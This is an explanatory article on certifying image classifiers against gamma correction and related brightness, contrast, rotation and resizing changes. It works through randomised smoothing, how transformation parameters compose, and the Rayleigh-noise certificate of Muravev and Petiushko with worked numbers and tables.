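# Certified robustness of neural networks to multiplicative image transformations

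## Image changes, certificates and randomised smoothing

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its robustness is certified for a given picture and a stated set of changes when a mathematical proof shows that no change in the set alters the label. Most research on certified robustness deals with small additions to pixel values that an adversary chooses. A smaller literature deals with changes that cameras and photo editors make to whole pictures, such as brightening, blurring or rotating them. Some of these changes are multiplicative, which means that applying the change twice has the same effect as applying it once with the two parameters multiplied together. Gamma correction is the standard example. In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) built what were, to their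 knowledge, the first classifiers with certified robustness to gamma correction. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's single answer with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the picture.

### Gamma correction

Write every colour value in a picture as a number between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (full intensity). Gamma correction with factor γ raises each value to the power γ:

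G_γ(x) = x^γ

Gamma correction with γ = 0.5 changes a pixel value of 0.5 to √0.5, about 0.71, which is lighter. With γ = 2 the value becomes 0.25, which is darker, and with γ = 1 it stays the same. For any positive γ, the values 0 and 1 don't change, and all values between them stay within that range. To a human eye, the result looks like a change of brightness.

Gamma correction is common in image enhancement and medical imaging, and is also used to simulate changes in lighting. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025), for example, varies γ from 0.1 to 10 for this purpose. Two simpler, related operations are brightness shift, which adds the same constant to every pixel value, and contrast scaling, which multiplies every pixel value by the same positive factor.

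### What such changes do to an undefended network

Two labelled image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 holds colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually crop each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels.

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, measured how accurately ordinary networks label images after brightness and contrast changes, using 500 test images from each collection. For each image they drew 100 random changes from the permitted range and counted a failure if the network mislabelled any of the altered copies. They also ran adaptive attacks, which concentrate on the ends of the range or adjust the change step by step to raise the network's error. The table gives the share of images that the networks still labelled correctly.

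| Accuracy of undefended networks | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Brightness ±40%, random draws | 44.4% | 19.6% |
| Brightness ±40%, adaptive attacks | 42.6% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40%, random draws | 21.0% | 1.2% |
| Brightness and contrast ±40%, adaptive attacks | 9.6% | 0.0% |

A person would easily recognise most of these pictures, and the random attack needs no knowledge of the network. However, the figures record the worst of 100 tries on each image, and a single random shift does much less damage. Li and colleagues also do not clip shifted values back to the range from 0 to 1, so part of the drop may come from values that no ordinary image file could hold.

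Newer and larger networks have the same weakness in some form. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families, which turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The models were generally not robust across nine kinds of everyday edit, including brightness and contrast changes. *Chroma Clues* (2026), a study of detecting synthetic images from their colours, found that gamma correction was one of the edits that most degrade the features its detector relies on.

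### Why a bound on pixel distance is not enough

The distance between two images is usually measured by the ℓ2 norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every colour value. Most certificates guarantee that the label stays the same for every image within some ℓ2 distance, called the radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by the full 255 levels of an ordinary image file, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

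A small change to every pixel is enough to use up this budget. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that number is about 388. Shifting every value by 0.4 therefore moves the picture an ℓ2 distance of 0.4 × 388, or about 155. On a uniformly mid-grey picture, even a mild gamma correction of γ = 1.1 lowers each value from 0.5 to about 0.467, which is a distance of 13. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' summary of their ImageNet results is 3.0, and their classifier was both correct and certified at that radius on only 12% of images. If every value changes by the same amount, a radius of 3.0 allows a change of just under two levels out of 255.

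An ℓ2 certificate covers some brightness changes, but only ones too small to notice, because it must protect against changes in all 150,528 directions at once. These include countless speckle patterns that no photo editor would produce. Gamma correction moves the image along a single curve, and one number, γ, determines how far. A useful certificate for gamma correction should therefore be a range of γ.

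### Testing against attacks and proving a certificate

The table above reports tests, which can establish only that a network fails. When each image was tested with ten random brightness shifts, the undefended ImageNet network of Li and colleagues classified 31.6% of the images correctly under every shift. That figure fell to 26.6% with twenty shifts, 21.6% with fifty and 19.6% with a hundred. Because there are infinitely many possible shifts, no test can try them all, so the accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on the accuracy under all possible shifts.

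Defences that rest on such tests have a poor record, because an attacker needs only one opening that the defender did not think of. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how researchers answered one-step attacks by training networks on attacked images, and attackers moved to attacks with several steps. Researchers then introduced defensive distillation, which attackers also targeted.

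A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set alters the label, so it covers even attacks within that set that nobody has thought of. Most certification methods are conservative, meaning they sometimes fail to find a proof for a picture whose label would have held. The share of pictures certified is therefore a lower bound on the share whose labels hold, while attacks give an upper bound.

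### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Proving anything directly about a large neural network is very hard, because its decision boundaries are too complicated to follow. Randomised smoothing gets around this by building a second classifier out of the first. The original network is the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns whichever class f gives most often when someone adds random noise to the picture:

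g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here N(0, σ²I) is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every colour value, with standard deviation σ. Write p_A for the probability of the leading class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Others had proposed the technique and proved weaker guarantees before; the exact one comes from Cohen and colleagues, who showed that the answer of g cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

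R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard Gaussian variable falls below 1.28 nine times out of ten.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling:

1. Make a small batch of noisy copies of the picture (100 in the experiments of Cohen and colleagues), run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent class as the candidate, A.
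2. Make a fresh and much larger batch (100,000 copies) and count the votes for A. The batch has to be fresh because A may have won the first round partly by luck.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A.
4. If the bound is one half or less, abstain: the smoothed classifier gives no answer for this picture.
5. Otherwise use the bound in place of p_A, set p_B to 1 − p_A, and read off R.

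The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a 1934 method for estimating a proportion from a count. If 90 of 100 noisy copies vote for A, the true p_A might well be lower than 0.9. The bound is the value of p_A at which a count of 90 or more would occur with probability α, the error rate that the user accepts. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, write it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where k is the number of votes for A among n copies. At α = 0.001, 90 votes out of 100 give a bound of 0.775, while 90,000 out of 100,000 give 0.897. The probability that the procedure issues a false certificate is at most α, or one in a thousand in this example.

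If σ = 0.25 and the lower bound on p_A is 0.9, then p_B is at most 0.1, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. This radius covers a change of about 80 levels out of 255 in one colour value, or about 8 levels in each of 100 values. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A can make the radius smaller than necessary. If the remaining votes were spread over several classes, and one could show that no other class had a probability above 0.05, the radius would grow to 0.37.

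The reason behind the formula deserves a closer look, since certificates for other kinds of noise follow the same pattern. Suppose someone moves the picture by δ. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ, and the votes may shift. All that the sampling has revealed about the base classifier is that around x it answers A with probability at least p_A. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst classifier compatible with that fact, the one that loses the most votes for A after the move. By an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, this worst classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ and answers A only on the side that the picture is leaving. Its probability of answering A after the move is

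Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the move. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a move of 0.2 brings the probability down to 0.68, and a move of 0.32 brings it down to one half, where A loses its majority. No real network can do worse than this, so any shorter move is safe. Nor can anyone improve the radius without learning more about the base classifier, because the worst case is itself a possible classifier.

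The proof assumes nothing about the network's design or size, which is why smoothing scaled to ImageNet when other certified defences did not. However, the base classifier must handle noise well. A network trained only on clean images tends to classify noisy copies inconsistently, so p_A falls towards one half and the radius towards zero. The usual remedy is to train the base classifier on images with the same noise. Lin and colleagues count this among the method's main practical burdens because it makes training take more computation and can lower accuracy on clean images. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (late 2025), Sun, Mao and Vechev still describe smoothing as the most widely used probabilistic certification method, with the drawback that no single noise level works well for both small and large radii.

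### Certified accuracy

A certificate shows that the label will not change, whether or not the label is correct. For example, a classifier that gave every image the same label would have perfect certificates. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and for which the certificate covers a stated range. Abstentions count as failures.

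More noise lets randomised smoothing certify larger radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 0.50, it labelled 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0.

For gamma correction, Muravev and Petiushko define certified accuracy at a factor γ as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificates contain γ. Such certificates require randomising the transformation parameter instead of adding random noise to the pixels. In their notation, the base classifier f labels the image x after a transformation ψ_β with a randomly drawn parameter β, and the smoothed classifier returns the class c for which P(f(ψ_β(x)) = c) is largest.

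Li and colleagues did this for brightness, drawing the shift from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4. Certifying shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction then requires σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) to exceed 0.4, which happens when p_A exceeds 0.84. On ImageNet, their certified accuracy over that range was 70.0%, and accuracy under both random and adaptive attacks was 70.4%, so the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy were only 0.4 percentage points apart. They had also trained the base classifier on randomly shifted pictures, so the gain over the undefended network's 19.6% comes from that training as well as from the smoothing. The Gaussian formula carries over easily because brightness shifts add, so that a shift of 0.1 followed by one of 0.2 is a shift of 0.3, whereas gamma factors multiply.

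## When transformation parameters multiply instead of add

The Gaussian formula works for brightness because of how an attacker's and a defender's changes to the same picture combine. The attacker shifts every pixel value of a picture x by γ. The defender receives only the shifted picture, applies a random shift β and passes the result to the base classifier. The base classifier therefore labels pictures that have been changed twice, but p_A, the probability used to compute the certificate, is based on its answers on copies of x changed only once.

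This gap is easy to close for brightness. If the attacker shifts the brightness of x by γ and the defender then shifts it by β, the result is a single shift of β + γ, which the defender could also have drawn when smoothing x itself. The attack changes only the probability of each picture, by moving the centre of the total shift's Gaussian distribution from 0 to γ.

The worst-case argument for pixel noise then applies to the total shift. Suppose σ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9, and the attacker brightens the picture. The worst base classifier returns A only when the total shift is below 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.51. After an attack of γ = 0.3, β must be below 0.21, which happens with probability 0.70, so A keeps its majority. The same holds for any γ below 0.51.

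The argument fails if two transformations in a row don't amount to one transformation of the same kind. Li and colleagues point out that rotating a digital image twice by 15° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°. Each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighbouring ones (interpolation), and doing this twice gives different values from doing it once. The base classifier then receives images that never arise when smoothing x, so p_A gives no information about them.

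Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, computed a Gaussian radius for 30 CIFAR-10 images as if rotations composed exactly, and then tried random rotations within that radius. For 14 of the 30 images they found a rotation that broke the supposed certificate, though on four other datasets they found at most one such image. When they retrained the network and masked the corners of the CIFAR-10 images, they found 10. That number fell to zero when they replaced the two successive rotations with one rotation by the summed angle.

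### Additive, multiplicative and resolvable transformations

Write ψ_γ for a transformation with parameter γ. It composes additively if, for every picture and every pair of parameters,

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{β+γ}(x)

Fischer and colleagues proved that the Gaussian radius holds for any such transformation, with the size of the parameter taking the place of the distance between pictures. Muravev and Petiushko replace the sum with a product and call a transformation multiplicatively composable if

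ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{βγ}(x)

If the transformation has several parameters, each one multiplies its own counterpart. Gamma correction satisfies the definition by the rule for powers of powers:

G_β(G_γ(x)) = (x^γ)^β = x^{βγ} = G_{βγ}(x)

For example, if the attacker applies γ = 2 and the defender draws β = 1.5, the base classifier receives the image x³. The attack stretches the smoothing distribution instead of shifting it. With γ = 2, every possible draw doubles, so the distribution's centre and spread both double.

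Both definitions are special cases of a wider one. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if, for each attack parameter γ, there is a function r_γ with

ψ_β(ψ_γ(x)) = ψ_{r_γ(β)}(x)

For additive transformations, r_γ(β) is β + γ, and for multiplicative ones it is βγ. The function must also be smooth, send different values of β to different results, and have a derivative that is never zero. These conditions guarantee that the combined parameter has a probability density we can calculate from the density of β. Raising pixel values to the power γ = 0 would violate these conditions, because βγ would be 0 for every β the defender draws. It would also turn every non-zero pixel value into 1, and no later correction could recover the image.

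Given r_γ, the general procedure for certifying γ is to work out the distribution of r_γ(β), find the base classifier for which class A would lose the most votes when this distribution replaces the original one, and check that A still wins. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) uses a looser definition of a resolvable transformation, which requires only that the combined parameter depend smoothly on the other two, but still names the restriction to resolvable transformations as the major limitation of its method.

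A transformation can give the same result in either order of application without being additive. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) state in *GSmooth* that such "commutable" transformations can use the Gaussian radius just as additive ones can. Gamma correction is a counterexample, because βγ = γβ but the Gaussian radius for γ itself is wrong. Their theorem compares how fast the combined parameter changes with the attacker's parameter and with the defender's, and the plain Gaussian radius follows if the two rates are equal. For a sum, both rates are 1. For the product βγ, they are β and γ, which are usually different. If β has a Gaussian distribution centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, an attack of γ = 2 produces a distribution centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, whereas a shift would leave the standard deviation unchanged.

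### Positive parameters and an identity of 1

The identity parameter, which leaves an image unchanged, is 0 for a brightness shift and 1 for gamma correction. Gamma parameters must be positive, because a negative power would push pixel values above 1 and is undefined for a pixel value of 0.

This rules out drawing γ directly from a Gaussian distribution centred on 0, which would give a negative power half the time. Centring it on 1 makes negative draws rarer, but with a standard deviation of 0.5, they would still occur about 2.3% of the time. A Laplace distribution has the same problem because it also covers all negative numbers.

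Li and colleagues found that the exponential distribution, which produces only positive values, worked best for Gaussian blur. The blur parameter is the squared radius, which is never negative and adds under composition. Its identity is 0, where the exponential distribution peaks. The identity for gamma correction is 1, so the same distribution puts too much probability near 0. If its median is set to 1, about one draw in fifteen falls below 0.1, and a power of 0.1 lifts a mid-grey value of 0.5 to 0.93. Muravev and Petiushko call the exponential distribution unsuitable for gamma correction because they want the probability concentrated around 1.

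Stretching an exponential distribution gives another exponential distribution, so the worst-case argument still holds and any resulting certificate would be sound. But the base classifier would have to label many washed-out pictures, which tends to lower p_A and make the certificate less useful. Muravev and Petiushko therefore chose the Rayleigh distribution, whose density is zero at 0 and, for a median of 1, highest at about 0.85.

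### Turning products into sums

The other route keeps the Gaussian distribution and changes the parameter. Logarithms turn products into sums:

log(βγ) = log β + log γ

Gamma correction is therefore additive in log γ, and the identity, γ = 1, corresponds to log γ = 0. The defender draws a number b from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and applies gamma correction with the power e^b. Since e^b is positive for every b, the power is never negative. It has a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.

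The Gaussian theorem certifies every attack for which log γ lies between −R and R, where R comes from the same formula as the ℓ2 radius. Undoing the logarithm gives the range of γ:

e^(−R) < γ < e^R

With σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.9 on p_A, and p_B = 0.1, R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and the certificate runs from e^(−0.64), about 0.53, to e^(0.64), about 1.90. Within that range, a mid-grey value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.27 to 0.69. For a uniformly mid-grey ImageNet picture, the darkest version is at an ℓ2 distance of about 90 from the original, thirty times the largest radius in the ImageNet summary of Cohen and colleagues.

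The two ends of the interval are always reciprocals, so a certificate that covers a doubling of γ also covers a halving. The ends are not equally far from the identity, γ = 1, since 1.90 is 0.90 above it and 0.53 is 0.47 below. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it rescales σ and R by the same factor.

Both methods are in use. Korzh and colleagues smooth contrast with log-normal noise and gamma correction with Rayleigh noise. Muravev and Petiushko accept that taking the logarithm solves the problem, but they argue for smoothing γ directly because a skewed distribution such as the Rayleigh may give better certificates for some values of γ.

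### Where composition breaks down

Whether parameters add or multiply depends partly on how they are written, since taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. It is harder to determine whether a transformation composes at all, because many transformations compose mathematically but no longer do once a computer has to store the result.

| Transformation | How the parameters combine | What breaks the rule in stored data |
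|---|---|---|
| Gamma correction | Multiply | Rounding |
| Contrast scaling | Multiply | Clipping and rounding |
| Audio volume, as a factor | Multiply | Clipping and rounding |
| Brightness shift | Add | Clipping and rounding |
| Rotation | Add | Interpolation and rounding |
| Resizing and restoring the size | Multiply | Interpolation and rounding |

**Contrast and brightness.** Scaling pixel values by 1.5 and then by 0.5 is the same as scaling them by 0.75, provided that nothing limits the values in between. Li and colleagues write the contrast factor as e^k, so k is the logarithm of the factor, and the k values add when scalings are combined. However, an ordinary image file can't hold a value above 1, so software replaces anything larger with 1, which is called clipping. Scaling a pixel value of 0.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, which is clipped to 1, and scaling that by 0.5 gives 0.5. A single scaling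 by 0.75 gives 0.6. A pixel value of 0.9 also ends at 0.5 after the two scalings, so the difference between the two pixels can't be recovered.

Clipping also affects the composition of brightness changes, even though their parameters add. Raising a pixel value of 0.8 by 0.3 and then lowering it by 0.3 should give 0.8 again, but clipping the intermediate value of 1.1 to 1 makes the result 0.7.

The proof does not apply if clipping happens between the attacker's change and the defender's random change, as it does when the attacker's picture is saved to a file before the defender receives it. Clipping after the random change is harmless, because it counts as the first step of the base classifier, and the theorem allows any base classifier. A contrast certificate still holds for factors that clip nothing. A picture whose brightest value is 0.8 can be multiplied by any factor up to 1.25, but many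 photographs contain values at or near 1 and can't be brightened that much without clipping.

The brightness and contrast certificates of Li and colleagues assume no clipping. Muravev and Petiushko object that an attacker usually has only a digital copy of a signal and can't alter the original. This criticism is fair for image files, so the certificates cover a somewhat different attack from ordinary photo editing.

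Changing the volume of a recording multiplies the signal by a constant. Engineers measure these changes in decibels, a logarithmic scale. A change of β decibels multiplies the signal by 10^(β/20), so a change of 1 decibel followed by a change of 2 decibels equals a change of 3. Fischer and colleagues tested their method on one-second recordings of spoken commands, with Gaussian noise on the decibel value and an allowance for rounding errors. The base classifier labelled 93 of 100 recordings correctly. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 92% for changes of up to 1 decibel and 83% for changes of up to 3 decibels (a factor of 1.41). These figures are less secure because the allowance for errors held for only about three-quarters of recordings.

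The same paper also reports an attempt to bound the error for individual recordings whose volume an attacker had already changed. This worked for 92 out of 100. In the other eight, the error was far larger because large parts of the louder version had exceeded the range of the 16-bit format and been clipped to its limit.

**Resizing.** Muravev and Petiushko also experimented with shrinking or enlarging a picture by a factor r and then restoring its original size, which makes it less sharp. In theory, composing two such transformations multiplies their factors. But with perfect interpolation, restoring the size would exactly undo the first step and leave the picture unchanged. The interpolation error is therefore the entire effect that the classifier has to withstand, and it also prevents composition.

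Shrinking a picture does more damage than enlarging it. If the software averages two neighbouring pixels with values 0.2 and 0.8 into one pixel of 0.5, enlarging the picture again can't recover the original pair. Muravev and Petiushko considered absorbing the error with Gaussian pixel noise, but the average error on CIFAR-10 was too large for the classifier to remain acceptably accurate. The problem persisted on ImageNet, which has larger pictures.

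Li and colleagues certify a different form of scaling, which doesn't restore the original size and fills any empty border with black. Interpolation also rules out a direct certificate here, so they test many fixed scaling factors, certify a small ℓ2 distance around each resulting picture, and prove that every factor in between stays within that distance. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 26.4% for scaling by up to 30%, compared with 70.0% for brightness shifts of up to 0.4, even though scaling was the milder attack on an undefended network. Under adaptive attacks, that network still labelled 49.8% of images correctly for scaling and 18.4% for brightness. Much of the loss in certified accuracy comes from the pixel noise that this method requires. Accuracy on unaltered images was 50.8% for the scaling classifier and 72.2% for the brightness one.

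### Why gamma correction is a clean test case

Gamma correction keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so no clipping is needed. Raising the new values to the power 1/γ restores the original values exactly. Each new value depends only on the old value of the same pixel, so no interpolation from neighbouring pixels is needed either.

At full numerical precision, which Muravev and Petiushko call the idealised setting, composition therefore holds for every valid picture and every positive γ, apart from tiny errors in computer arithmetic. Only rounding can break it. With γ = 10, a value of 0.5 becomes about 0.00098, and raising that to the power 0.1 restores 0.5. A file with 8 bits per colour channel would store 0.00098 as 0, which stays 0 under every later correction.

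## The certificate from Rayleigh noise

In the idealised setting, Muravev and Petiushko draw the defender's random power β from a Rayleigh distribution. This distribution describes the length of an arrow in the plane whose two coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A length is never negative, so every draw is a valid power, and lengths near 0 are rare because both coordinates would have to be small at once. For z ≥ 0, the density p and the probability F of a draw below z are

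p(z) = (z/σ²) · e^(−z²/(2σ²))

F(z) = 1 − e^(−z²/(2σ²))

Muravev and Petiushko set σ to 1/√(2 log 2), about 0.85, which puts the median at 1. The second formula then becomes

F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²)

A draw therefore exceeds z with probability 2^(−z²). Half of all draws exceed 1, one in 16 exceeds 2, and one in 512 exceeds 3. About 16% fall below 0.5. About 0.7% fall below 0.1, which is about a tenth of the share for the exponential distribution.

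### The theorem

Suppose the smoothed classifier returns class A for a picture x. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of A under the smoothing noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of every other class. The theorem requires that the transformation be multiplicatively composable, that β have a Rayleigh distribution, and that p_A exceed p_B. It assumes nothing about the base classifier. Under these conditions the smoothed classifier also returns A for the transformed picture ψ_γ(x) whenever γ lies between γ₁ and γ₂, which are the only solutions of

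F(F⁻¹(p_B)/γ₁) + F(F⁻¹(1 − p_A)/γ₁) = 1

F(F⁻¹(p_A)/γ₂) + F(F⁻¹(1 − p_B)/γ₂) = 1

Here F⁻¹ converts a probability into a quantile, so 90% of draws fall below F⁻¹(0.9). The lower end γ₁ is always less than 1, and the upper end γ₂ is always greater than 1. A computer can solve both equations by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the solution.

The theorem would certify even a class with less than half the votes. For example, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2 give an upper end of 1.17. In practice, the smoothed classifier would abstain in this case.

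### Why the worst base classifier is a threshold

Suppose the attacker applies γ = 1.5. The base classifier then receives the picture raised to the total power z = βγ, whose distribution is a stretched copy of the original one. Dividing the stretched density by the original density gives

(1/γ²) · e^(z²(γ² − 1)/(2σ²γ²))

For any γ above 1, this ratio increases with z. With γ = 1.5 and a median of 1, it is 0.49 at z = 0.5, 0.65 at z = 1 and 2.07 at z = 2. This attack therefore makes total powers near 0.5 about half as likely and those near 2 about twice as likely.

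The defender knows only that the base classifier predicted A with probability at least p_A before the attack. In the worst case, the classifier predicts A only where the attack removes the most probability, which is at the smallest powers. It then predicts A exactly when z ≤ F⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9, this threshold is 1.82.

No other base classifier consistent with p_A can do worse than the threshold classifier. If another classifier does not answer A for some powers below the threshold, it must answer A for powers above the threshold that had at least as much probability before the attack. Let t be the density ratio at the threshold. The attack multiplies probabilities below the threshold by at most t and probabilities above the threshold by more than t. After the attack, the powers above the threshold where this classifier answers A therefore have at least as much probability as the powers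 below the threshold where it does not.

This is the Neyman–Pearson argument again, with the original and stretched densities as the two hypotheses of a statistical test. Fischer and colleagues used the same steps for additive parameters with Gaussian noise, where the ratio of the shifted density to the original also changes in only one direction. Muravev and Petiushko keep the structure of that proof but use the ratio of the stretched density to the original instead.

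A rival class B gains most from the attack if all its votes lie at the largest powers, above F⁻¹(1 − p_B). Since βγ falls below a threshold exactly when β falls below the threshold divided by γ, the two probabilities after the attack satisfy

probability of A ≥ F(F⁻¹(p_A)/γ)

probability of B ≤ 1 − F(F⁻¹(1 − p_B)/γ)

As γ grows, the bound for A falls and the bound for B rises, so they meet exactly once. Setting them equal gives the equation for γ₂.

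An attack with γ below 1 shifts the total power towards 0, and the density ratio falls with z instead of rising. The worst classifier then returns A only for powers above F⁻¹(1 − p_A) and B only for powers below F⁻¹(p_B). Comparing the two probabilities again gives the equation for γ₁.

### The closed form

The Rayleigh distribution has a property that makes these equations easy to handle. Dividing a quantile by γ raises the probability of exceeding it to the power 1/γ²:

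1 − F(F⁻¹(p)/γ) = (1 − p)^(1/γ²)

The equations for the two ends become

p_A^(1/γ₁²) + (1 − p_B)^(1/γ₁²) = 1

(1 − p_A)^(1/γ₂²) + p_B^(1/γ₂²) = 1

If the defender has no separate bound for the runner-up and sets p_B to 1 − p_A, the two terms in each equation are equal, so each must be one half. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

γ₁ = √(log₂(1/p_A))

γ₂ = √(log₂(1/(1 − p_A)))

With p_A = 0.9, log₂(1/0.9) is 0.152 and log₂(10) is 3.32. Their square roots are the ends of the certificate, which runs from 0.39 to 1.82. Within it, a mid-grey value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.28 to 0.76. With p_A = 0.99, the two logarithms are 0.0145 and 6.64, and the certificate runs from 0.12 to 2.58.

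When the median of β is 1, these end points are percentiles of β. At p_A = 0.9, they are the 10th and 90th percentiles. An attack of γ moves the median of the total power from 1 to γ. For γ above 1, the worst classifier predicts A only when the total power is below 1.82, the 90th percentile of β, so A loses its majority when γ reaches 1.82.

To certify a given γ, p_A must exceed 1 − 2^(−γ²) if γ is above 1, and 2^(−γ²) if γ is below 1. The threshold is 0.841 for γ = 1/2 but 0.9375 for γ = 2, and 0.926 for γ = 1/3 but 0.998 for γ = 3. The Rayleigh certificate therefore extends further towards small powers, which lighten the picture, than towards large ones, which darken it. With log-normal noise, the two ends of the certified range would always be reciprocals.

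Muravev and Petiushko also derive the closed form in a second way, by adapting an optimisation framework that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. For any λ ≥ 0, the probability of A after the attack is at least λ · p_A minus the total amount by which λ times the original density exceeds the stretched density. For γ below 1, the largest of these lower bounds is p_A^(1/γ²), and requiring it to exceed one half gives the same γ₁. With p_A = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the best λ is 2.92 and the bound is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

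The certificate can be derived a third way, from a theorem by Li and colleagues that covers any smoothing density and any resolvable transformation. Let ξ(p) be the smallest probability that an event can have after the attack if it had probability p before. The predicted label does not change if ξ(p_A) + ξ(1 − p_B) exceeds 1. For Rayleigh noise and γ above 1, ξ(p) is F(F⁻¹(p)/γ), and the condition becomes the equation for γ₂. The Rayleigh theorem is therefore a special case of an existing result, and its contribution is a formula simple enough to evaluate by hand.

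### Can a better proof widen the interval?

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) calls a certificate "tight" if it is the best one obtainable from the prediction probability alone. Like the Gaussian radius, the closed form is tight in this sense, because the threshold classifiers that lose their majority at γ₁ and γ₂ could exist. They are possible for any picture with at least one pixel value strictly between 0 and 1, because every power then produces a different picture.

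On ImageNet, with Rayleigh noise and γ between 0.5 and 1, Korzh and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 66% for their own method and 61% for that of Muravev and Petiushko. Korzh and colleagues numerically bound how quickly the smoothed classifier's probabilities can change with the transformation parameter. But no method can derive a wider valid interval from the same p_A and noise, so the five extra points must come from higher values of p_A, through training for example, or from numerical error.

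### What a bound on the runner-up adds

As with the Gaussian radius, a separate bound on the runner-up can widen the certificate. The table gives the certificates that Muravev and Petiushko calculated for several pairs of bounds.

| p_A | p_B | γ₁ | γ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.52 |
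| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | 1.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 2.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 3.16 |

With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4, the certificate covers only 0.86 to 1.15. If p_B falls to 0.2, the equation for the lower end becomes

0.6^(1/γ₁²) + 0.8^(1/γ₁²) = 1

An exponent of 2 solves the equation exactly, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so γ₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The upper end has no such simple solution and is about 1.33. The resulting interval is almost the same as the one p_A = 0.7 gives when nothing is known about the runner-up. Similarly, p_A = 0.7 with p_B = 0.1 certifies a slightly wider interval than p_A = 0.8 with p_B = 0.2.

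The benefit is much smaller when the base classifier is confident. At p_A = 0.99, no other class can have a probability above 0.01, and lowering that bound to 0.005 raises the upper end of the certified interval only from 2.58 to 2.67.

### The scale cancels

The scale σ of the Rayleigh distribution doesn't appear in any of the formulas for γ₁ and γ₂. Composition explains why. Multiplying every random power by a constant c has the same effect as applying a fixed gamma correction of c to the picture before the voting begins:

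ψ_{cβ}(x) = ψ_β(ψ_c(x))

A larger σ therefore makes the base classifier vote on darker copies, and a smaller σ on lighter ones. Changing σ can change p_A, but a given p_A always gives the same interval, whatever σ is.

The Rayleigh parameter σ acts like the mean of the noise in additive smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proves that the certified radius for Gaussian noise does not depend on the mean, although a well-chosen mean may raise p_A and lower p_B. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) makes the same point for a wider class of noise. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise, also written σ, does multiply the radius directly.

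Muravev and Petiushko considered two ways of centring the powers on the identity, setting either their median to 1 (σ ≈ 0.85) or their mean to 1 (σ ≈ 0.80). They compared one smoothed 110-layer network for each choice on CIFAR-10 and found that setting the median to 1 gave better certificates.

The two settings are very close. A Rayleigh distribution with a mean of 1 has a median of 0.94, so switching between them is equivalent to a fixed gamma correction of 0.94, which moves a mid-grey value from 0.50 to 0.52. With only one network per setting, some of the gap could be due to chance differences in training. The comparison justifies a default, but it doesn't establish that 1 is the best median. Since every σ gives a valid certificate, a user could tune σ on training images.

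### Rayleigh noise as skewed additive noise

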